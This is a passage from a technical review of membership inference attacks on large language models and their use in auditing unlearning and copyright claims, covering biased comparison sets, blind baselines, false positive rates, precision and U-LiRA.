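In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the training portion of the Pile, the text collection on which those models trained, and non-members from its test portion. No kind of text except computer code gave an AUC above 0.6. They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the members. This change alone raised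 the AUC of the best attack on the largest model from 0.579 to 0.796.

### Differences other than date

Matching dates is often not enough. The Project Gutenberg dataset contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910. Its members come from a collection downloaded in 2019, and its non-members are books the site added later. But the site had since changed the preface it attaches to each book, for instance by ending links in ".html" instead of ".htm", and these changes distinguished members from non-members. Using only the text of the books, Das and colleagues flagged 16.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, their classifier still had an AUC of 0.89, partly because old spellings such as "mediæval" were less common in the later additions.

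File formats can have the same effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, after swapping about 0.1% of the data for documents of their own. They had paired these documents by source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair went into the training data. The developer's own release was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the swaps, so it served as the model that had not seen the added documents. In one group of pairs, the members were papers with text extracted from LaTeX source files, and the non-members were papers with text extracted from PDFs. The developer's release, which had trained on neither, separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers scored all the papers in one format, the AUC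 fell to about chance. A newspaper could easily cause the same problem by supplying clean archive copies for comparison with articles that the developer had scraped from web pages.

In the same experiment, training on some arXiv papers made *other* arXiv papers more probable, raising their average log-probability per token by 0.042. Papers that were themselves in the training data gained only another 0.023. Banaei and colleagues compared groups of 13 arXiv papers with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, none of which they had inserted into the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers doesn't average out the bias from comparing different sources. Similarly, a model trained on most of a newspaper's archive has probably learned the newspaper's house style, so even an article outside its training data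 may look like a member when compared with a blog post.

Two groups can also match well on average but differ in a few unusual texts. The non-members in LAION-MI are foreign captions machine-translated into English, narrowed to a subset that a classifier found hard to tell from the members. But about 0.3% of the members contained a non-breaking space, a character the translation program never produces. Das and colleagues searched for rare strings of this kind and flagged 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Such a small group barely changes the AUC, but an auditor who flags only the surest members may be flagging exactly these texts. Whether a blind baseline finds such a problem depends on which features it uses. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied its own blind baselines to recent text and image benchmarks and found severe differences in most of them, but rated LAION-MI mostly unaffected.

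### Duplicates and near-copies

Removing duplicates can introduce a bias if the auditor does it to only one group. Duan and colleagues released their comparison sets as a benchmark called MIMIR. Many of the Pile's test documents share passages with its training documents, so the researchers removed test documents that overlapped too much. They measured overlap as the share of a text's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that also occur in the training data. For runs of seven words, the average overlap was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles and 76.9% for code from GitHub.

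The filter removes ordinary texts full of stock phrases from the non-members but leaves such texts among the members. Meeus and colleagues measured the damage with their bag-of-words classifier:

| Part of the Pile | Original random split | Non-members with over 80% overlap in runs of 13 removed | Non-members with over 20% overlap in runs of 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |
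| PubMed | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |

The attacks also improved. On the largest Pythia model, the plain loss attack's AUC on PubMed papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780 under the strictest filter. Duan and colleagues cautioned researchers against adopting that filter for benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues explain why even mild filtering is unsound if the developer compares test documents only with training documents. Suppose a rare document exists in two copies. Deduplication removes one copy if both land in the training data, but keeps both if they land in the test data. The only sound approach is to deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it at random, which nobody can do once training is over.

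Near-copies also make it unclear what counts as a member. If the developer trained on one newspaper's version of a wire story, another newspaper's version with a new headline and two altered sentences is not strictly a member, though nearly all of its text was in the training data. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in known members with similar ones and ran the loss attack with a threshold that flags 10% of true non-members. The attack flagged only about 2.5% of the edited members, a lower rate than for true non-members, even though almost all of the edited members' content was in the training data.

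An auditor therefore has to decide before the test how to treat near-copies, and the right choice depends on the complaint. Someone worried about a leaked address will count any version that contains the address. A publisher who wants to show that a developer copied a whole book should allow for famous passages that the model could have learned from quotations elsewhere, as Meeus and colleagues point out. An auditor who excludes near-copies has to apply the same rule to both groups, removing a forget-set text that overlaps heavily with the rest of the training data just as they would a comparison text.

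### How a biased comparison misleads an unlearning audit

Suppose the newspaper's forget set consists of its articles from 2019. The developer trained the model on data up to 2023, and an auditor compares the forget set with the newspaper's articles from 2024, which can't have been in the training data. A model retrained without the 2019 articles has still been trained on many other accounts of that year's events, but on none of 2024's, so its loss will tend to be lower on the forget set. If its losses are normally distributed, with a mean of 2.60 on the 2019 articles, a mean of 2.86 on the 2024 articles, and a standard deviation of 0.35 in each group, the AUC is 0.70, even though this model was trained on neither group.

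The example can also include the original model and a third model, whose developer raised the loss on the forget set until the attack failed. In this example, the developer had also held out some of the newspaper's 2019 articles at random before training. For simplicity, all three models have an average loss of 2.86 on the 2024 articles and 2.60 on the held-out 2019 articles.

| Model | Average loss on the forget set | AUC against 2024 articles | AUC against held-out 2019 articles |
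|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 2.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Over-suppressed | 2.86 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An auditor who requires an AUC of 0.50 against the 2024 articles will fail the retrained model, which is the standard unlearning is supposed to meet, and will pass the over-suppressed model, whose loss on the articles is well above that of a model that never saw them. Anyone with the held-out articles could detect this over-suppression. An AUC of 0.30 is as informative as one of 0.70, because an attacker can reverse the guesses and pick out the texts the developer tried to delete.

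Comparing the AUC before and after unlearning doesn't reveal the mistake either. A drop from 0.77 to 0.50 looks like complete success, and a developer who tunes the unlearning to pass this audit will push it towards over-suppression.

A blind baseline would have shown the auditor that the 2024 articles were a poor comparison, but it can't show what AUC successful unlearning should produce. A baseline that reads the dates might reach an AUC of 0.99 on these articles, while an attack using the retrained model's loss reaches only 0.70. If the comparison is biased, only a retrained reference model shows the correct AUC. An auditor without one needs comparison texts for which the correct AUC is 0.50.

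### How to run a blind baseline

1. Prepare both groups exactly as the attack will receive them, with the same file format, the same headers and the same rule for cutting texts to length.
2. Set aside about a fifth of the texts for testing, and keep everything by one author in the same part. When Das and colleagues separated authors in this way on BookMIA, the AUC of their classifier fell from 0.914 to 0.803. So some of its success had come from recognizing authors and their characters, but most had not.
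3. Train several kinds of classifier. A date rule and a bag-of-words classifier are quick to build. For outliers, Das and colleagues list every run of one to five words, pick the one with the highest ratio of members to non-members containing it, and repeat. They then flag any test text that contains a chosen run. Wang and colleagues add classifiers based on embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content produced by a separate language model.
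4. Report the AUC on the test texts, and the true positive rate at the false positive rate that the audit will use. With 1,000 texts in each group, an AUC near 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.013. With 150 it is about 0.033, so a blind AUC of 0.55 could easily be chance.
5. Look at the words that the classifier relied on, remove the cause, and test again on fresh texts.
6. If possible, run the attack itself on a model that trained on neither group. The AUC should be close to 0.50. This is how Banaei and colleagues caught the difference between LaTeX and PDF text. The model should have read other material from the same period as the target model, or the check may miss the advantage that the retrained model had on 2019 articles in the example above.

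If a blind baseline can distinguish the two groups of texts, the auditor should replace the comparison texts. A better classifier might still find a difference when the baseline fails, so Meeus and colleagues treat the baseline's AUC as a lower bound on how distinguishable the groups are.

### Remedies that use chance

The most reliable way to get comparable groups is to choose at random which texts the model trains on. Other methods are meant to correct the comparison after training. The table gives blind AUCs for random splits and regression discontinuity (Meeus and colleagues), checkpoint splits (Wang and colleagues), and two kinds of debiasing (Eichler, Champeil and colleagues, 2024, in *Nob-MIAs*).

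| Remedy | What the auditor needs | Blind AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split before training | A developer who held texts out | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Checkpoint split | Saved checkpoints, the training data and its order | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on a random half | The model's weights and texts it has not seen | 0.50 by design |
| Regression discontinuity | A known cutoff date and many texts on both sides | 0.53 |
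| Debiasing by matching n-gram overlap | A large choice of known members and non-members | 0.82 |
| Debiasing by choosing unclassifiable texts | The same | 0.58 |

A random split is easy if the developer plans for it. Deduplicating all the data together and then randomly setting aside a few percent of each source before training would give any later audit a fair comparison. Das and colleagues point researchers to DataComp-LM, a project whose training pools are random samples from a crawl of 240 trillion tokens. Its models train on a filtered version of each pool, so the auditor has to apply the same filter to texts from outside the pool. *Hubble* (2025) provides models trained on data with chosen texts inserted a known number of times, and the texts inserted zero times serve as non-members. Both are good for testing an unlearning method, but neither can show what another company's model has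 retained.

Banaei and colleagues applied the same idea more effectively by flipping a coin to decide which text in each matched pair to train on. With the developer's release as a reference model, they needed only 13 pairs to detect training on a collection with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. For single documents, the same comparison of the two models caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1% when one threshold covered all sources. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of source raised this to 16.5%. Well-matched comparison texts therefore support a claim about a newspaper's archive much better than a claim about one article.

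A checkpoint split compares texts from just before a given training step with texts from just after it, using the model saved at that step. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the two groups are alike on average, and the split is effectively random even if the model has since finished training. Wang and colleagues built the Pythia test described earlier in this way, and the six attacks they tried did no better than chance. They used the models saved at step 97,000 and drew the non-members from the next 1,500 steps, which end near the end of the first pass through the data. Four kinds of blind baseline had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Their benchmark, *CheckMIABench*, also covers OLMo, an earlier open model with 7 billion parameters, where the highest AUC was 0.521.

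The test is too small to distinguish an AUC of 0.50 from one of 0.52. Its texts are a random mixture of all the training data, most of it English, so an attack that works on only one kind of text might go unnoticed. The comparison also holds only for the model at the chosen checkpoint, because the finished model was trained on the non-members too. An auditor who ran an unlearning procedure on the checkpoint could learn something about the procedure, but not about the released model. The comparison also requires knowing the order of the training data, which few developers publish.

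Fine-tuning needs less cooperation. The auditor takes a finished model and a set of articles it was not trained on, trains the model further on a random half of them, runs the unlearning procedure on that half, and uses the other half for comparison. This tests the unlearning procedure fairly, but on texts that the model was trained on recently and perhaps several times. Meeus and colleagues consider it an open question how such results carry over to pre-training, where a model may have processed each article once, long before training ended.

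### Repairs after the fact

Regression discontinuity is a method from economics for cases where a cutoff decides who gets a treatment. Families just below an income limit for a benefit are much like those just above it, so any difference in how they fare is probably due to the benefit. Meeus and colleagues applied this method to OpenLLaMA, an open model whose arXiv papers end in February 2023, by comparing papers from that month with papers from March. The blind AUC fell to 0.53, and the attacks did little better than chance.

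Even texts written a month apart can differ noticeably. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a formatting label from one conference's template. Eichler and colleagues object that the method requires many documents close to the cutoff, and that the cutoff dates developers declare are often wrong. The method also doesn't suit the newspaper's 2019 articles, which were published years before the cutoff of a model trained on data up to 2023.

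Debiasing means selecting similar groups of members and non-members from texts whose membership is already known. Eichler and colleagues tried this on Gutenberg books from the same period, after removing the telltale prefaces. Random samples of the two groups had a blind AUC of 0.84. Choosing non-members that overlapped with other training books as much as the members did removed most of the difference in overlap, but only lowered the blind AUC to 0.82. The researchers then trained a classifier and kept the books it was least certain about. A newly trained classifier had an AUC of 0.58 on these books. The best attack on OpenLLaMA had an AUC of 0.740 on the random samples and 0.634 on these books. But books that a classifier can't place may be unusual, so the result may not hold for other books.

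Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt at matching in *OLMo-Detect*. They built comparison sets for the OLMo 2 models from nine kinds of training data, searching for members whose word frequencies matched those of the non-members. They also matched dates and text quality where they could. The average blind AUC was 0.50, but the best attack reached 0.68, mainly because of curated mathematics problems. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, attack AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

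Differences in difficulty that word frequencies don't capture probably inflated the 0.68. The blind baseline was a bag-of-words classifier, so it tested only word frequencies, which the researchers had already matched. They had also removed overlapping texts only from the non-members, and the same kind of one-sided step biased MIMIR. Banaei and colleagues matched their pairs on difficulty, measured by a model that had read neither text, and on their main set of documents no attack that used only the target model had an AUC above 0.57. The two studies used different texts, however, and OLMo 2 may really have memorized the mathematics problems, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

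Texts written by a language model can be misleading substitutes when auditors can't find suitable human non-members. Synthetic articles can have any date and style, and they can't have been in the training data. But language models write text to which language models assign high probability, and most attacks treat high probability as a sign of membership. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) reports attacks on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, using Wikipedia texts. With human non-members, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.66. When Llama 3.1 wrote the non-members by continuing the openings of the human ones, the AUC dropped to 0.20. When GPT-Neo wrote them itself, the Min-K%++ attack had an AUC of 0.02, which means it rated nearly all of the synthetic texts as more member-like than the real members.

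The zlib score was an exception. In Naseh and Mireshghallah's experiments, its AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.62 to 0.96 when the comparison text came from another model, Llama 2, although the target model and the members were the same. These figures count against their suggestion that dividing by compressed size makes the score more robust. The zlib score seems to be detecting machine-written text too, but it rates that text as less likely to be a member, whereas the other scores rate it as more likely. An auditor who used synthetic articles for comparison could therefore find, before the developer has deleted anything, that the newspaper's articles look forgotten by one score and thoroughly memorized by another.

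## Setting the false positive rate and stating the uncertainty

An auditor who has a score and a fair set of comparison texts still has to decide how high the score must be to count as a detection. The auditor also has to say how far the measured error rates could be from the true ones, and whether they apply to the disputed text.

### Two attacks with the same AUC

Suppose Attack A gives 10% of members a higher score than any non-member and scores all other texts at random. Attack B gives 10% of non-members a lower score than any member and scores all other texts at random. Under Attack A, those 10% of members always outrank a random non-member, and the other members do so half the time, so the AUC is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.55 for Attack B.

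| FPR | TPR of Attack A | TPR of Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 55.6% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a flag from Attack A multiplies the odds of membership by about 100, while a flag from Attack B multiplies them by at most 1.11 at any threshold.

Real attacks differ in the same way. Carlini and colleagues found that the loss attack that guessed membership correctly 60% of the time on an image classifier caught no members at an FPR of 0.1%. An older attack with an accuracy of only 53.5% did better at low false positive rates. The AUC obscures such differences because more than half of it comes from false positive rates above 50%, which no attacker could use. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, together with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes,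 because ordinary axes squeeze everything below an FPR of 1% against the left edge.

Similarly, when Hayes and colleagues varied one setting of the RMIA attack on a small language model, the AUC stayed roughly the same while the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% fell to zero.

### Which mistake matters for which claim

When a newspaper accuses a developer, the more serious mistake is a false positive, because it leads to a false accusation. A developer who certifies that a model has forgotten the article risks a false negative, in which the attack fails to detect an article the model still holds.

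A very strict threshold makes a certification test easier to pass. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the attack's TPR was 3.8% at an FPR of 1%, but only 0.19% at an FPR of 0.1%. Suppose a developer deletes nothing and runs such an attack on 1,000 articles the model was trained on. At an FPR of 1%, the attack would flag about 38 articles, compared with 10 for a model that had never seen them. At an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag about two, compared with one, so the developer could claim near-perfect forgetting.

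In most tests, the null hypothesis is that a text is a non-member. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) reverses this to find test questions that a model has not been trained on. Its null hypothesis is that a question is contaminated, so the error it controls is passing a contaminated question as clean. A certificate of forgetting should likewise start from the assumption that the model has not forgotten the article, but this test is harder to calibrate. The auditor would have to know how articles score when an unlearning procedure has failed to remove them. Ordinary members are a poor substitute, because the procedure isn't designed to raise the loss on those texts.

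### What a count of zero proves

If an attack raises no false alarms on n independent non-members, the highest FPR that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is about 3/n. No false alarms among 3,000 non-members therefore bounds the FPR at about 0.1%. Three false alarms among 3,000 would give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.29%.

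Few experiments have that many comparison texts for each condition. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers into the training data several times, but had only about 100 pairs for most repetition counts. The threshold for an FPR of 1% therefore depended on one or two scores, and for papers inserted eight times or more it was the highest non-member score. They treat the high detection rates for these papers as a sign that repetition makes a text much easier to detect, not as precise figures.

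By the same formula, an attack that flags none of 100 deleted articles could still have a TPR of about 3%. If its TPR was only 2.5% before deletion, this result is weak evidence of forgetting. The attack would flag none of the 100 articles about 8% of the time even if the developer had deleted nothing. If its FPR is 1%, it would flag none about 37% of the time on a model that had never seen them. The result therefore multiplies the odds of forgetting by less than five. The auditor would need roughly 400 articles to have about an 80% chance of telling a flag rate of 2.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

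These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors on articles from one newspaper are not. They also assume that the auditor fixed the score and threshold in advance, so they don't apply if the auditor tries ten scores and reports the one with the fewest false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that when the threshold is set on reference models, the false positive rate on the target model differs from the intended rate.

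### How common are members among the candidates?

How likely a flagged text is to be a member depends on the base rate, the share of candidate texts that are members, as well as on the FPR. Suppose an attack with a TPR of 2.5% and an FPR of 1% is run on 10,000 candidates.

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged text is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
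| 5,000 (half) | 125 | 50 | 71% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 2.5 | 99 | 2.5% |

The last column is the attack's precision. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that precision had made published attacks look better than they were, because researchers often tested on datasets with five members for every non-member. On such a mix, an attack on one image classifier had a precision of 87%, although it wrongly flagged 64% of non-members. Calling every image a member would have given a precision of 83%. When Rezaei and Liu changed the mix to one member for every five non-members, the same attack's precision fell to 21%. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, proposed measuring precision when only a small fraction of candidates are members.

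In the OLMo 2 experiment, the attack's precision at a false positive rate of 1% was 79% when half the candidates were members, 17% when one in 20 was, and 0.8% when one in 500 was. The attack detected 79% of papers inserted eight times, but if only one candidate in 500 had been such a paper, 87% of its flags would still have been wrong.

For an accusation, the right base rate is a matter of judgement. It may be high for a newspaper whose site the developer is known to have scraped, and very low for a page picked from the web at random. For a certificate of forgetting, the developer admits that every article in the forget set was in the training data, so the relevant base rate is how often this kind of unlearning fails. Usually nobody knows that rate, so a report should give the precision for several plausible base rates.

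### From error rates to a lower bound on leakage

Differential privacy is the same kind of (ε, δ) guarantee as certified unlearning, but it compares training with and without a single record. Suppose the outcome is that the attack flags the text. Its probability is the TPR if the text was in the training data and the FPR if it was not, so the guarantee implies

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR].

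With a TPR of 2.5%, an FPR of 1% and δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 2.5, or about 0.92. For Attack A at an FPR of 0.1%, it must be at least 4.6.

A careful auditor would use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR. Suppose the attack flagged 25 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members. At 95% confidence, the TPR could be as low as 1.6% and the FPR as high as 1.8%, so the lower bound on ε is zero. With ten times as many texts and the same rates, the bound would be about 0.6. The calculation also requires that texts were included in or left out of the training data at random. Zhang and colleagues accept this use of membership inference because an auditor who controls the data can randomize which texts are included.

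The guarantee also limits how much more likely a text is to go unflagged when it wasn't in the training data. Attack B gives some non-members scores that no member gets, so it violates the guarantee as badly as Attack A does, although it would be useless to an accuser. In an unlearning audit, over-suppression produces a similar pattern, with deleted texts scoring below all the comparison texts. An auditor who looks only at low false positive rates will miss this, so the audit should report both ends of the ROC curve.

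A small lower bound can't establish privacy or forgetting, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible outcome and an attack tests only some of them. For example, an attack that guessed by coin flip, ignoring the model, would have equal true and false positive rates, and so a lower bound of zero, even on a model that reproduces the article word for word.

### The rate an accuser needs

The FPR discussed so far comes from running one model on many non-members. Zhang and colleagues require an accuser to establish a different rate, which is how often the attack would flag one fixed text across *other training runs* that excluded it.

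Their example of a "bad model" shows how far the measured FPR can be from the true FPR for the disputed article. Suppose that half of all training runs without the article end with a loss of 0 on it, and the other half with a loss of 1. Every other non-member always has a loss of 1, and the attack flags any text with a loss below 0.5. The true FPR for the article is 50%, but the measured FPR on other non-members is zero. A test on 3,000 of them would support an upper bound of 0.1%, which is 500 times too low for the article. The example is extreme, but attacks' decisions on individual texts do vary between real training runs, as described earlier.

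A certificate of forgetting has the reverse of this problem, because an attack with a high average TPR may have no power to detect a particular article.

Since outsiders can't repeat the training runs, Zhang and colleagues hold that no attack on a production model, present or future, can have a proven FPR for an arbitrary text. They also reject three substitutes:

- Texts published after the model's cutoff date differ from older ones in ways that have nothing to do with training, as the previous section showed.
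- Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have collected a particular source long before the cutoff, in which case none of the supposed members were in the training data.
- Unpublished drafts of an article were certainly not in the training data, but the published version may be better written, and other websites may have quoted it.

Quotation can have a very large effect. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability in the novels, because so many Wikipedia pages mention him. Comparing the two versions of the text would wrongly suggest that the model had been trained on the books. A ranking test on random text planted in advance avoids this problem,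 but it can't be used for an article published without such text.

### Do courts need a proven error rate?

One reply is that courts accept weaker evidence than statisticians do. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) notes that most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not, and that plaintiffs almost always prove copying with circumstantial evidence of access and similarity. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) lists membership inference among the possible evidence of access, but adds that courts must consider the quality of statistical evidence.

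A lower standard of proof helps only if the court knows how weak the evidence is. In the bad-model example, suppose the loss on the article is always 0 when the developer has trained on it. A flag then doubles the odds of membership. If the probability of membership was 50% beforehand, it rises to 67%, which is enough for a civil claim. If it was 10%, it rises to 18%, which isn't enough. But an expert who relied on the measured bound of 0.1% on the false positive rate would tell the court 99.9% in the first case and 99.1% in the second. A membership score can reasonably prompt an investigation or add a little to other evidence, but nobody can say how much it adds without knowing the error rate.

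Courts have also had better evidence available. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model's behaviour. The paper adds that US courts admit technical evidence only if it is reliable.

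The other reply is that the developer could retrain the model or disclose its data. Retraining works in principle, but bounding the FPR for one article at 1% would take about 300 training runs without that article, all with no false alarms. At GPT-4's estimated training cost of $100 million, those runs would cost about $30 billion. The auditor could use fewer runs by assuming a shape for the distribution of losses, as LiRA does, but the error rate would then depend on that assumption.

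A single retraining run is still useful for judging a collection. Banaei and colleagues compared their model with one trained with the same recipe on the original data in a different random order. This second model was almost as good a reference as the exact counterfactual, requiring 14 matched pairs instead of 13. An outsider would probably do worse, because few outsiders could reproduce the data mixture exactly.

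If developers disclosed their training data, an accuser would not need the attack, since anyone could search the data for the article. Ertan and colleagues warn that contracts, privacy law or intellectual property law may prevent access to training data even during litigation. The fair-learning paper suggests that courts could respond by shifting the burden of proof to developers.

Zhang and colleagues' argument is therefore convincing against a newspaper that has only a finished model. It is weaker against a developer, who can at least repeat the training and unlearning on a smaller scale and measure both error rates there. A developer who certifies forgetting has little excuse not to do this.

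### False alarms on close neighbours

The average FPR can also be misleading because attacks make more mistakes on non-member texts or images that resemble members. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of supposed members and a low measured FPR. The developer responds with non-members that closely resemble those on the list. If the attack flags many of these as members too, the judge has reason to dismiss the evidence.

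They tested this on image classifiers by searching a public dataset for images of the same class that the model represented internally in nearly the same way. On one classifier, LiRA's FPR was 0.011% on ordinary non-members and 1.1% on these neighbours. That increase would be a serious problem for an accuser who had promised one false alarm in 9,000, since the rate on neighbours was about one in 90. For some other attacks and for images altered on purpose, the rate rose by a factor of several thousand. The largest increases are hard to interpret because the starting rates were so low that they may depend on one or two images.

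Rezaei and Liu compare this with forensic science. In tests of matching bullets to guns, the error rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when examiners could no longer assume that the right gun was among the candidates. They conclude that attacks can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorized, but cannot reliably identify which of those examples it was trained on.

The evidence for language models is mixed. In the experiments described in the previous section, lightly edited members looked less like members than true non-members did, but training on some papers made other papers from the same source look more like members. Counting near-copies as members doesn't solve the problem, because *What Really is a Member?* (2025) finds that planted texts can still cause errors in both directions.

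### Controlling the share of false accusations

A newspaper that tests thousands of articles will want a list of the ones the developer used. At an FPR of 1%, testing 5,000 articles that the developer never used would still flag about 50 of them. Two recent methods aim to keep the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of non-members among the flagged texts, below a chosen limit.

Both start by comparing each article with known non-members, called calibration texts. If k of n calibration texts score at least as high as the article, its p-value is (1 + k)/(n + 1). The auditor then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the m articles from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last rank r at which the p-value is at most r/m times the chosen limit, and flags the first r articles. For 100 articles and a limit of 10%, the p-value at rank r must be at most r/1,000. With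 99 calibration texts, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the procedure flags either at least ten articles or none, whereas with 999 it could flag just one.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on image classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. Using LiRA with a 15% limit and equal numbers of members and non-members, they found that 14.5% of discoveries were false. This is within the limit, but their theorem gives a tighter bound of 7.5% for that mix, which suggests that its assumptions didn't quite hold. They also applied the method to a model that had undergone exact unlearning, where it limited the share of examples wrongly reported as *not* forgotten. That protects the developer rather than the people whose data the developer was supposed to delete.

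In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) split long documents into passages, combined several membership scores for each passage, and gave extra weight to the strongest passages. They tested scientific papers on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The share of false discoveries stayed below the 10% limit, but the method identified only 11% to 13% of the papers even when every paper was a member. On a model fine-tuned for two passes on medical questions and answers, it identified about 75% of members when half the candidates were members.

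On the scientific papers, perplexity, a version of the loss, had an AUC of only 0.53, while a combination of scores trained on labelled examples reached 0.76. The higher AUC should be compared with a blind baseline, because a trained combination can also learn differences between the texts themselves.

A list of documents that keeps to such a limit will often be very short. In the OLMo 2 experiment, with a limit of 5%, the same kind of procedure identified no members using the plain comparison of the two models. Dividing each document's score by its estimated uncertainty let it identify 54 of 4,832 members when half the candidates were members, but essentially none when 5% or fewer were.

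The guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the calibration texts with the non-members under test would not change the distribution of scores. Niu and colleagues prove that if the probability of any event differs by at most δ from its probability under an exchangeable distribution, the bound on the false discovery rate rises by at most δ. In the medical data, using more long answers for calibration pushed the rate above the 10% limit when one candidate in ten was a member. They also suggest using texts published after a model's release as non-members, but this would break the assumption for the newspaper's older articles. Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to the list on average and doesn't give an error rate for any one article on it.

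### What an audit should report

Banaei and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about single documents should report the TPR at a low FPR and the precision at a stated base rate, and that a result with only an AUC should count as evidence about a collection. An audit of forgetting needs somewhat more. At a minimum, it should state:

1. the exact claim, and whether a false alarm or a missed detection would do more harm;
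2. the score and the threshold, how the auditor chose them, and how many others the auditor tried;
3. the number and source of the members and non-members, and how well a blind baseline separates them;
4. the TPR at several false positive rates, with confidence intervals, and both ends of the ROC curve on logarithmic axes;
5. the same figures for the original model, and the highest TPR that the results on the unlearned model still allow;
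6. the precision at several plausible base rates;
7. the FPR on close neighbours of the flagged texts;
8. the limit on false discoveries, if the audit names individual texts, and the evidence that the calibration texts are comparable;
9. whether the error rates come from many texts tested on one model or from repeated training runs.

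## Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the data

An ordinary membership inference attack tests whether a text was in the training data. In an audit of forgetting, nobody disputes that the articles were, since the developer has named the ones it claims to have removed. The auditor needs to know whether the unlearned model now responds to those articles as a model never trained on them would, so the attack should test whether a text was deleted or was never in the training data.

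After unlearning, a text falls into one of three groups: the model was never trained on it, was trained on it and unlearned it, or was trained on it and kept it. LiRA compares a text's loss only with losses from models that kept the text and models never trained on it, so it has to classify an unlearned text as one or the other. Suppose an article's loss averages 2.5 in models that kept it and 2.6 in models never trained on it, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and unlearning has raised the loss to 2.86. LiRA favours "never trained on" by about 22 to 1. But only about one retrained model in 200 would have a loss that high, so the article looks like neither. Munis, Sabato and colleagues deal with this in *MALTO at SVELA* by training a classifier on a language model's internal signals to sort texts into all three groups.

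### U-LiRA, step by step

U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues introduced in their 2024 work on inexact unlearning, replaces LiRA's "kept" models with models that trained on the text and then unlearned it. To test one article, the auditor does the following:

1. Draw a random training set that includes the article, and train a model on it.
2. Run the developer's unlearning procedure on that model with the article in the forget set, and record the loss on the article.
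3. Train another model on the same data without the article, and record its loss too.
4. Repeat this many times, and fit one normal curve to the "deleted" losses and another to the "never seen" losses.
5. Measure the loss in the model under audit. The height of the "deleted" curve at that point, divided by the sum of both heights, is the probability that the model deleted the article, if both histories were equally likely beforehand.

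Perfect unlearning would give a probability of 0.5 for every text, because the two curves would coincide.

Most research on unlearning before Hayes and colleagues used population attacks, which apply one rule to all texts. The strongest one they tried trains a classifier on a single unlearned model's outputs for half of the deleted examples and an equal number of unseen ones, then tests it on the rest. A single rule can miss unlearning that errs in different directions for different texts.

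| Article | Average loss if deleted | Average loss if never seen | Observed loss | U-LiRA's probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.85 | 95% |
| B | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.35 | 95% |

The unlearning procedure raised the loss too much on article A and too little on article B. If half the forget set resembles A and half resembles B, the deleted articles have the same average loss as unseen ones. An attack with a single loss threshold then has an AUC of 0.5, but U-LiRA detects both errors.

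### What the usual attack missed on images

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They ran each unlearning method on 40 random forget sets per classifier, each containing 200 images of one class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half of which served as reference models and half as targets.

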